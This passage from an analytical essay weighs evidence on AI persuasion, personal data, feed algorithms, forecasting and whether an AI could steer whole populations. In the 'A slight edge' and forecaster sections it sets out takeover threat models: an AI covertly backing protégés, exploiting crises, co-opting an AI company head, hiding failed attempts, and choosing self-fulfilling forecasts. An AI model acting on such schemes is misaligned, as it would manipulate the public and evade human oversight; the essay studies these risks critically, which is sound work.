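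Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. It would average 15.9 percentage points, or 26.1 among people who began by disagreeing. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

### Larger gains from personal data

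The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 debate people online after giving it a few facts about them, such as age and political affiliation. The odds that people moved towards its side were 81.2 per cent higher than with human debaters (as described in *Sensed but Not Told*, 2026), which would turn an even chance into about 64 per cent. This figure combines the benefit of the data with any advantage that an AI has over a person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. GPT-4 without the data did not clearly beat the human debaters, which suggests that the data helped but does not show by how much.

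Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality or political ideology. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated these messages as more persuasive than ordinary ones and were willing to pay or donate more after reading them. *Annie, Are You Okay* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites earlier field research in which adverts matched to people's inferred personality brought more clicks and purchases. Those adverts ran on Facebook, so some of the gain may come from how its software selected the users who saw them. Few people who see a Facebook advert buy anything, so even a large percentage increase in purchases would be a tiny number of percentage points.

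Other studies attribute persuasion to personalisation without testing its effect separately. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out that every persuasive conversation in a well-known experiment on conspiracy beliefs was personalised, so the effect of an unpersonalised one is unknown. They also describe a project by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that received unpersonalised answers, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

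### Opinions, ratings and acts

The experiments of 2026 gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 Americans to rank three drug companies as investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order the software had assigned in advance. With half of them, GPT-5.4 tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. In that half, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others. That half also moved closer to the AI's order on average.

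The same participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings shifted towards the AI's order by about 27 points in both groups, so the large effect of personal data on the rankings did not appear in the ratings. Personal arguments may have swayed people who were nearly indifferent between two companies, but with 240 participants the discrepancy could also be partly chance.

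Yazan and colleagues found that personalising an argument can make it less persuasive. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city whose experts wanted money set aside for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI then argued that the experts had exaggerated. When it explained its points using the listener's job, studies or hobbies, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less than when it made the same points plainly. But personalisation had no detectable effect on whether people approved the budget. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved it changed their minds.

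How much a strategy changes people's opinions may also be a poor guide to how much it changes what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and across the eight strategies the correlation between the two effects was 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, but the first experiment, with 15 combinations of model and prompt, also showed almost no correlation. The prompt to use facts was among the best for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures.

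The 0.43 pp effect is on stated opinions, so it is weak evidence of how much personal data would change what people do, but none of this shows that the change would be large.

The petition experiments also suggest that personal files could help a campaign choose whom to contact. The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause but had not acted, while opinions changed mostly among people who did not support it. A campaign with good records could find those supporters and contact only them, using the same message for everyone.

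### When tailoring helps and when it backfires

Personal facts seem to help more when they bear on the decision. A person's income and age are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, so an adviser who mentions them is giving relevant advice. Comparing a flood barrier to the listener's hobby adds no information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such additions, which made the replies about 21 words longer, may have diluted the argument. In politics, the relevance of personal facts probably falls somewhere between these two cases. Yazan and colleagues also note that personalisation in Salvi's debates worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

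Giving an AI personal information about someone can make them less willing to take its advice, at least at first. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the AI had a summary of a long survey on the participant's personality, life events and hobbies. For a second, it had notes from the previous days' conversations, and for a third, it had no personal information. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice than the third group. Their willingness rose over the week, and the survey group nearly caught up with the third.

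On that first day, the second group's AI had instructions to personalise but no notes, because there had been no earlier conversations. People still resisted its advice. Since it knew nothing about them, they must have been reacting to how it talked. Most other measures, including how close people felt to the AI and how many impossible suggestions they accepted, did not differ between the groups. The AI with notes did draw out more personal details as the days went on, so memory may be more useful for collecting information than for persuading people.

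Misjudging a reader can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked Americans to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading a short post for each. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a very different sort of person. In one experiment, the matched posts raised more than the generic ones. In the other, they did not, but the mismatched posts raised less.

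This matters because most files contain guesses. Suppose a message that suits an anxious person raises £1 more than a generic one from anxious people and £1 less from calm ones, and that the opposite is true of a message for calm people. Chiron's scores would put someone on the right side of the average about 63 per cent of the time. The expected gain from personalising is then

$$0.63 \times £1 - 0.37 \times £1 = £0.26,$$

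about a quarter of what perfect knowledge would bring. If a mismatch cost twice as much as a match gained, the charity would do better to send everyone the generic message.

### What a fuller file might add

All these trials gave persuaders little information about each person. The most detailed information probably came from the DeepMind survey, which took people about 26 minutes. No published trial seems to have given a persuader years of someone's private messages, which is the case the archive argument is about.

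The closest evidence comes from public posts. Park, Park and colleagues at Seoul National University (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. They collected each person's earlier Reddit posts and comments, 784 on average, and trained one model to search this history for anything that might matter to the argument and another to write a short profile from the results. A third model then used the profile to predict which replies would change the person's mind.

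With the profile, the F1 score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 0.33 to 0.47. F1 combines how many successful replies the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts success. The model's ability to rank replies improved much less. Given one reply that changed someone's mind and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 65 per cent of the time without the profile and 68 per cent with it. Much of the gain in F1 may therefore come from the model predicting success more often. Predictions based on summaries of people's histories that ignored the argument at hand were often worse than predictions made with no history.

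Years of public posts improved a model's predictions a little, if the model could pick out the relevant details. The study tested only prediction, not whether the profiles could be used to write better arguments. Private messages might reveal more, especially about fears and loyalties that people do not discuss on Reddit.

It is possible to work out roughly how much room there is. Let $r$ be the correlation between a persuader's guesses about $b_{im}$, the personal part of a message's effect, and its true values. If those values follow a bell curve, the gain from choosing messages person by person is proportional to $r$. A persuader who gains 0.43 pp with imperfect knowledge would gain

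$$\frac{0.43}{r} \text{ pp}$$

with perfect knowledge. At $r = 0.4$ that is about 1.1 pp, less than a prompt to use facts adds. At $r = 0.1$ it is 4.3 pp, which would make a full archive more valuable than anything in the table above. Nobody has measured $r$. Hackenburg and colleagues read their result as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way, and that is the more natural reading, because the models knew each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. But it could also mean that the models knew too little, or made poor use of what they knew.

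### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made the most famous claim to have persuaded people by using large personal files. It worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then Donald Trump's before the 2016 election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Its parent company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, told newspapers that the firm had harvested millions of Facebook profiles to target people's "inner demons".

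Cambridge Analytica got its data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher who paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. The app also collected information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that it had exposed the data of up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica planned to infer people's personalities from their Likes.

In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the firm had obtained the data by deceiving the app's users, who had read that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. The UK's Information Commissioner, who had seized the firm's computers, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that its claim of 5,000 pieces of data seemed exaggerated and that its methods were mostly well-known ones using common technology. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them,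 but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff also had doubts. The Commissioner found no significant involvement in the UK's referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

Neither regulator tried to find out whether the adverts had changed any votes, and the firm left no randomised experiment that would answer the question. The case is therefore good evidence that a private company could obtain records on tens of millions of people, but not that it could do much with them. A firm that sells persuasion also has a strong incentive to overstate how well its methods work. The firm's failings do not show that the data were worthless, because a modern language model would make far better use of them.

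### The case for human resistance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most writers on propaganda assume. If listeners believed whatever they heard, he reasons, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Communication could have lasted only if people evolved the ability to tell useful messages from harmful ones, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. They keep their existing views unless they have good reasons to change them.

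Mercier finds the same pattern in history. Nazi radio propaganda, for instance, increased antisemitism in places where it was already strong and seems to have backfired where it was weak. On this view, persuaders mostly tell people what they were ready to hear. How a message is written also seems to make little difference. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, such as whether to tell a story or to stress gains or losses, and found only small average differences.

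The AI experiments fit part of this theory very well. Facts moved opinions more than psychological techniques did, as one would expect if listeners respond to reasons. But such listeners can also be persuaded by anyone who can keep supplying reasons without limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and earned more if they did well. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

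The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. A listener who needs a minute to check one claim cannot keep up with a speaker who makes several in a second. People can check whether a claim sounds plausible, but many false claims also sound plausible.

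Vigilance towards the speaker also has limits. In Rahman and colleagues' investment study, people felt more influenced by the personalised AI but did not rate it as more trustworthy or more correct. They had apparently noticed its influence and changed their rankings anyway. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested warnings. When a chatbot was told to promote sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of shoppers chose one, compared with about 22 per cent when the books were only placed prominently in search results. Warning shoppers in advance and labelling the books as sponsored reduced the figure only to 55.5 per cent. But choosing a book matters little to most people, and Mercier could reasonably reply that they would be more careful with a decision that could hurt them.

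Familiarity may weaken resistance further. In the DeepMind study, all three groups found the AI more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, as the week went on, whether or not it knew anything about them. Mercier says people reserve trust for competent and well-meaning speakers. An assistant that gives good advice every day earns that trust, and whoever controls the assistant could later misuse it.

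### Stephen Hawking's cat

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on the site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would have got his cat into a carrier. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who could not move, because an AI on a server would also have to get its way by talking. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his intelligence would not have helped him much with that. Hawking was far cleverer than the cat and could have predicted a good deal of its behaviour, but he could not have talked an unwilling cat into the carrier, even if he had spent his career studying cats.

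Hawking could understand the cat without controlling it, just as the café owner can predict a customer's order but not change it. The example is less convincing when applied to people, who, unlike cats, understand arguments and sometimes change their minds because of them. Patient owners also often get cats into carriers by leaving the carrier out for a few weeks with food inside. They find what works by trying things and watching what happens, which an AI with many users could do far faster.

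Cegłowski also doubts that a mind much cleverer than ours could think like a human, any more than we can think like a cat. But language models have something like a library in which millions of people explain why they did or did not do things, and we have nothing similar for cats. In the same talk, Cegłowski himself attributes the successes of AI to enormous collections of data.

A persuader who wants to sway a population also doesn't need to persuade everybody. In the debating experiments, 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Just over half of the initial opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the position, so it would be unreliable for anyone who needed to persuade one particular person.

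## From persuading individuals to steering populations

Steering a population takes more than persuading individuals. An AI could persuade everyone it talked to and still leave a country unchanged if it talked to only forty people. It must reach enough people, and the changes it causes must last long enough to matter. It also needs some idea of what will happen when those people talk to others, and it must have more influence than whoever is pushing the other way.

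### Adding up small changes

Suppose an AI talks to 5 per cent of a country's adults and moves each of them by 10 pp on some issue, and 40 per cent of that change lasts. The national average then moves by

$$0.05 \times 10 \text{ pp} \times 0.4 = 0.2 \text{ pp}.$$

The 10 points and the 40 per cent are close to what researchers have measured in one-to-one political conversations with AI. But those researchers paid people to take part, and someone at home can end the conversation at any time. In the United States, 5 per cent of adults is about 13 million people.

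Reaching everybody would raise the result to 4 percentage points. Few organisations could do that, but ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are already about 15 per cent of humanity. Reach is therefore probably the easiest part for a company that runs a popular chatbot, but it is much harder for a campaign that has to find its own audience.

Repetition could make up for fading. If the AI talked to the same people every month, each conversation added 10 pp, and 40 per cent of the total survived to the next month, the effect just after a conversation would build up to

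$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7 \text{ pp}.$$

Nobody has shown that effects add up this way. The second conversation may well have a smaller effect than the first, because the people who were easiest to persuade have already changed their minds.

Knock-on effects can add to a campaign's gain or cancel it. Someone who changes their mind may also persuade their spouse. But if the campaign becomes public and annoys people, a shift of only 0.21 percentage points in the opposite direction among the other 95 per cent would cancel the whole gain. AI models persuade better than elite human debaters, but a party loses that advantage once its rival uses the same model on the same voters.

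### When a fifth of a point matters

In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 percentage points, Arizona by 0.31 and Wisconsin by 0.63. If 0.2 per cent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.4 points, because one side loses what the other gains. A switch of that size from Biden to Donald Trump would have flipped Georgia and Arizona but not Wisconsin, and Biden would still have won, with 279 electoral votes instead of 306. So the AI in the example could decide a very close election, but it could not count on an election being that close. It would also have to change votes, which are harder to move than answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

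The same persuasive skill is worth far more in a small group. Imagine a committee of nine in which each member independently has a 45 per cent chance of voting yes. The chance of a yes majority is 38 per cent. If an AI raises each member's chance by 10 points, to 55 per cent, the chance of a yes majority rises by 24 points, to 62 per cent. The AI has to talk to only nine people, and the effect has to last only until the vote. Files on those nine would be useful to the AI, and it would gain little from adding files on the rest of the country.

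A shift of a fifth of a point is too small to matter for most other purposes. It would not overturn a referendum that stood at 60 to 40, or get a population to accept a policy that most people hate.

### Performative power

Economists usually measure a company's power by its prices or its share of a market, neither of which says much about a free service that ranks videos. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring how much a company can change what people do. In slightly simplified form, their definition is

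$$P = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big[d(z_i,\ z_i^{a})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $a$ is any action the company could take, such as adopting a new ranking. Person $i$ now does $z_i$ and would do $z_i^{a}$ after action $a$. The formula averages the expected distance $d$ between these two behaviours over everyone and picks the action with the largest average.

Say a video service has three users. A new ranking would make the first watch 20 minutes more news a day and the second 10 minutes less, and would not affect the third. The average change, counted in either direction, is 10 minutes, and if no other ranking would cause a larger one, the service's performative power is 10 minutes. Average news watching would rise by only 3.3 minutes, because the second user's decrease offsets part of the first user's increase. A platform can therefore have high performative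 power and still be unable to move a population towards a chosen outcome, although social steering does require high performative power.

Hardt and colleagues use the idea to separate learning about a population from steering it. Suppose a company has been using a model $\phi$ to predict what people will do, and is considering a new model $\theta$. Let $R(\phi, \theta)$ be the new model's error on people who are still behaving as they did under the old one. The error the company will actually see after the switch is

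$$R(\theta, \theta) = R(\phi, \theta) + \big[R(\theta, \theta) - R(\phi, \theta)\big].$$

The company can reduce the first term by studying its records, which is learning. The bracketed part is the change in error that comes from people reacting to the new model, and exploiting it is steering. For instance, the company might recommend long-running series because their viewers become easier to predict. As with Facebook's adverts, the company cannot work out this change from old records alone.

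Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can lower the company's error by at most $4LP$ compared with learning alone, where $L$ is how sharply the error can change when behaviour changes. If $P$, the company's power over people, is close to zero, the company gains almost nothing from steering, however large its archive.

They also work out where the power comes from in a simple market where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from the company, as video makers do to rank higher. A company has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, but that power cannot exceed a multiple of how much better its service is than the next best option. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, competition can reduce the power of both to zero, but they would regain it by colluding.

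This suggests that personal records can also help an assistant keep its users, an effect that persuasion experiments miss. An assistant that has kept notes on someone for three years is more useful to that person than a rival that would have to start again, so it becomes harder to leave. The notes may keep the user listening for another ten years, even if they add only half a point to the persuasiveness of each message.

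### Experiments on whole feeds

Researchers can estimate a platform's power over opinion by changing people's feeds at random. The average change in opinion is a lower bound on performative power for the people in the experiment, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average, while performative power counts them all.

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when Meta worked with outside academics. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched a random share of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. After three months, those switched had spent much less time on the platforms and had seen different political content, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In another, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content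 that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third. Attitudes again did not measurably change, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

Critics later pointed out that Facebook had emergency measures against unreliable news in place during part of this period. The ordinary feed may therefore have shown less unreliable news than usual, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

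A smaller experiment on X, formerly Twitter, got a different result. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For some participants, the extension moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms higher in the feed, and for others it moved them lower. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, getting warmer when they saw less hostility and colder when they saw more. The researchers did not need X's permission for the study, which was published in *Science* in 2025.

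*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain why Meta's experiments found nothing. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

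| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Thought criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Some people then followed conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Meta's researchers would have missed an effect like this, because they had only switched an algorithm off, and most of their participants had already used it for years.

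The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points for the question about the Trump investigations. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

About a fifth of American adults used X in 2023. If the algorithm had shifted opinion on the investigations by 5.5 percentage points among all of them, national opinion would have shifted by about 1.1 points, five times the figure in the reach calculation. Switching only the users still on the chronological feed to the algorithmic one would have shifted it by less than 0.3 points.

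The tilt may not have been intended. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. But whoever controls a feed could presumably tilt it on purpose. The effect did not depend on knowing much about each reader. The algorithm selected the posts people saw, week after week, and many users trusted it to do so.

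### Why societies are hard to forecast

When people influence one another, knowing what each person likes is not enough to predict what they will do together. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with an artificial music market. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

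All eight worlds started with the same songs and the same kind of audience, yet they produced different hits. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th for appeal, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a few early downloads could decide how popular the songs in between became. Someone with perfect records of every listener's taste could not have predicted which middling song would win.

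In a follow-up experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded less music overall. The social influence that made the market hard to forecast also made it easier for anyone who controlled the displayed counts to steer it.

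Forecasts of what will spread online have similar limits. In 2016, Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would be shared, using a vast amount of data on the content, the users and their past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. Prediction improves once sharing has begun. In 2014, Justin Cheng and colleagues found that a model given data on a Facebook photo's first five reshares could predict whether it would reach ten with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anyone trying to steer a population therefore has a much easier task if they can wait to see which posts start to spread than if they must pick them in advance.

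People also respond to policies and to predictions about their behaviour. If a town removes its speed cameras because its records show that hardly anyone speeds, more people will speed and the records will soon be out of date. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past economic data may hold only as long as the policy behind them does. A forecast can also bring about what it describes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts how a formula for pricing options "made itself true" because traders began to use it.

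These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could plan a society's course years ahead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, had similar doubts. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, the world itself limits how well anyone can do either task, and more intelligence would not remove those limits.

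### How well AI forecasts

AI has since caught up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI predictions with those of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

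The human scores in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in saying so because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute accepts that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time.

Live contests avoid the problem. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus runs a tougher match between its ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*,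 reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, effectively a tie. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are falsified or soon to be. "Soon to be" is about right for forecasting, where AI has matched a team of professionals but has not yet clearly beaten one. In experiments on persuasion, AI has changed opinions more effectively than skilled people, but that is not the same as getting people to act against their own interests.

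However, most tournament questions are about what will happen, while steering a population requires knowing what will happen *if* one acts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts cited in the post thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at this, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

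Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If a party tends to win when the economy is already failing, its victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. The institute is testing whether AI can tell prediction from causation in a strategy game, Freeciv. It uses a game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real country.

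The closest real-world evidence is encouraging for anyone trying to steer a population, because GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of economic trials quite well. But a trial usually treats a small part of a population and leaves everything else unchanged. A message that works on 2,000 people may have a different effect once 20 million have seen it, newspapers have discussed it and an opposing party has answered it.

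Forecasting accuracy also has a limit, which Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates by analogy with past advances, such as the improvement from the best human chess players to the best machines. The estimates imply that when a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that does happen, the best possible AI would give it, on average, between 54 and 62 per cent. They are openly speculative, and sport, chess and geopolitics may have quite different limits. If they are roughly right, an ideal forecaster would have a real advantage over other forecasters but would still often be surprised.

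AI forecasts that look many years ahead are untested, because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. Steering a population would require forecasting a society that AI was changing, and forecasts may be least accurate there.

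### Correcting course

An AI could steer public opinion without predicting it far ahead, much as a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. The thermostat measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. An AI could likewise measure opinion, act to shift it, and measure again. The argument from unpredictability depends on the premise that steering requires long-range prediction, so it doesn't rule out this method.

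Suppose opinion on some issue drifts at random, by about 1 pp in a typical week. After a year of drifting, it will typically have moved about $\sqrt{52} \approx 7.2$ pp from where it started. Now let an AI close half of the remaining gap every week, with no ability to predict the drift. The typical gap settles at

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}} \approx 1.15 \text{ pp}.$$

Frequent correction has achieved most of what a perfect forecast would have achieved. This is a good reply to Salganik's experiment, and the best one available.

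It does require strong influence and good measurements. In this example the AI has to move national opinion by nearly 0.6 pp in a typical week, three times what the AI in the reach calculation achieved. It also has to know where opinion stands. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 pp, which is larger than the gap the AI is trying to close, and reducing the error to 0.5 pp would take about 10,000 respondents a week. Behavioural records could replace the polls if the AI could infer opinion from what people post and search for. A live stream would be much more useful for this than an old archive because the AI needs to track current opinion.

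Some outcomes also can't be corrected once they have happened. An AI steering a population can correct a slow shift in attitudes to immigration, but not the result of yesterday's election or a war that has started.

### A slight edge

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) begins with a disagreement between two friends. One thinks there is something like an efficient market for power. Anybody who finds a new way to gain influence meets resistance, because people notice and adapt, whereas software stays broken until someone fixes it. The essay argues in response that dictators have taken over countries with ordinary human abilities, so an AI only slightly better than the best of them should be able to do it too.

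The AI in this scenario works through people, backing several ambitious individuals, dropping those who fail and putting more effort into those who advance. It can wait for a crisis, as Lenin waited for a war, and AI may cause one through mass unemployment. It may not need mass support at first. If it could win over the head of an AI company, it would gain access to that company's hundreds of millions of users and to the code its models write for everyone else.

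The historical cases show that seizing a country is possible. They are weaker evidence that anyone can do it reliably, because Lenin is remembered while the thousands of would-be Lenins who ended in prison or obscurity are forgotten. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and relies on backing a portfolio of protégés to make success more likely. If each protégé had a 1 per cent chance of taking power, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 63 per cent.

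That calculation leaves out the risk of discovery. Suppose the AI backs people one after another, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of exposing the whole scheme. However many attempts it makes, the chance of succeeding before being exposed is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

These figures are invented, but the ratio is what matters. A portfolio helps only if failures go unnoticed. A defender of the essay could answer that 17 per cent is alarmingly high for the overthrow of a state, and that an AI could make failures look like ordinary politics.

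One reader of the essay argued that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power and power will become less concentrated. Another replied that the companies with the most expensive machinery could keep the advantage for themselves. Who is right depends largely on how far the best persuader is ahead of the second best, and on whether the public can use the second best for free.

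The AI hardly needs the archive in this scenario. It needs to understand a few dozen ambitious or powerful people, most of whom have left long public records. Private messages from those people might help a great deal, as they would with the committee of nine, but everyone else's would not.

### A perfect forecaster with no audience

A machine that could predict exactly what every society would do after any event would still have zero performative power if it were sealed in a vault and nobody read its output, because its predictions would change nothing.

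Suppose only one person can see the machine's predictions. A trader can use them to get rich, and a prime minister's adviser can use them to choose the week of an election and to learn which minister will resign. The public never sees the predictions, yet they affect how it is governed. Institutions already use predictions to change people's lives without persuading them of anything. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether people will repay a loan and uses the prediction to decide who gets one.

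Suppose instead that the machine is allowed to publish forecasts, provided they come true. Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1950s, asking whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, traces the subject to this work by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon.

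Say a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that voters lean slightly towards the underdog. If the forecaster publishes $p$ per cent, the candidate gets

$$f(p) = 52 - 0.2\,(p - 50).$$

Publishing a forecast of 52 produces a result of 51.6, so the forecast is wrong, but publishing 51.67 produces exactly 51.67. As long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result, at least one forecast will match the result it produces.

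Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published. If the machine announces that 5 per cent of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week, the rest may stay calm and 5 per cent will withdraw it. If it announces 90 per cent, there may be a panic and 90 per cent will. The machine could therefore decide whether the bank survives without ever lying, by choosing which forecast to publish. The public would have to trust it, as they would if all its past forecasts had come true.

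An AI therefore needs a channel to steer a population, but that channel can be extremely narrow. Keeping a powerful forecaster away from the public would not make it safe if it still advised the people in charge.

### Attempts so far

People were trying to steer voters with computers long before chatbots. The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in New York in 1959, gathered 66 opinion polls covering more than 100,000 Americans and sorted the respondents into 480 types, such as Catholic, working-class women in eastern cities. For John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, it simulated how each type would react if religion became a bigger issue, and it advised Kennedy to confront anti-Catholic prejudice openly. The simulation's ranking of states outside the South correlated at about 0.8 with the actual vote, although its data came from 1958 or earlier.

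Kennedy did speak openly about his religion, and he won narrowly. But the historian Jill Lepore recounts in *If Then* (2020) that some of his advisers were already urging him to do this, and that his press secretary denied the campaign had used Simulmatics' machine. Although the company had a fair forecast and a client with an audience, it is still impossible to say whether it changed any votes. It later studied public opinion in Vietnam for the US Defense Department, with poor results, and went bankrupt in 1970.

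Russia's Internet Research Agency had its own channel in 2016, when its staff ran false American accounts on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, so the operation failed at the first step of the reach calculation. The study also found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, though the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

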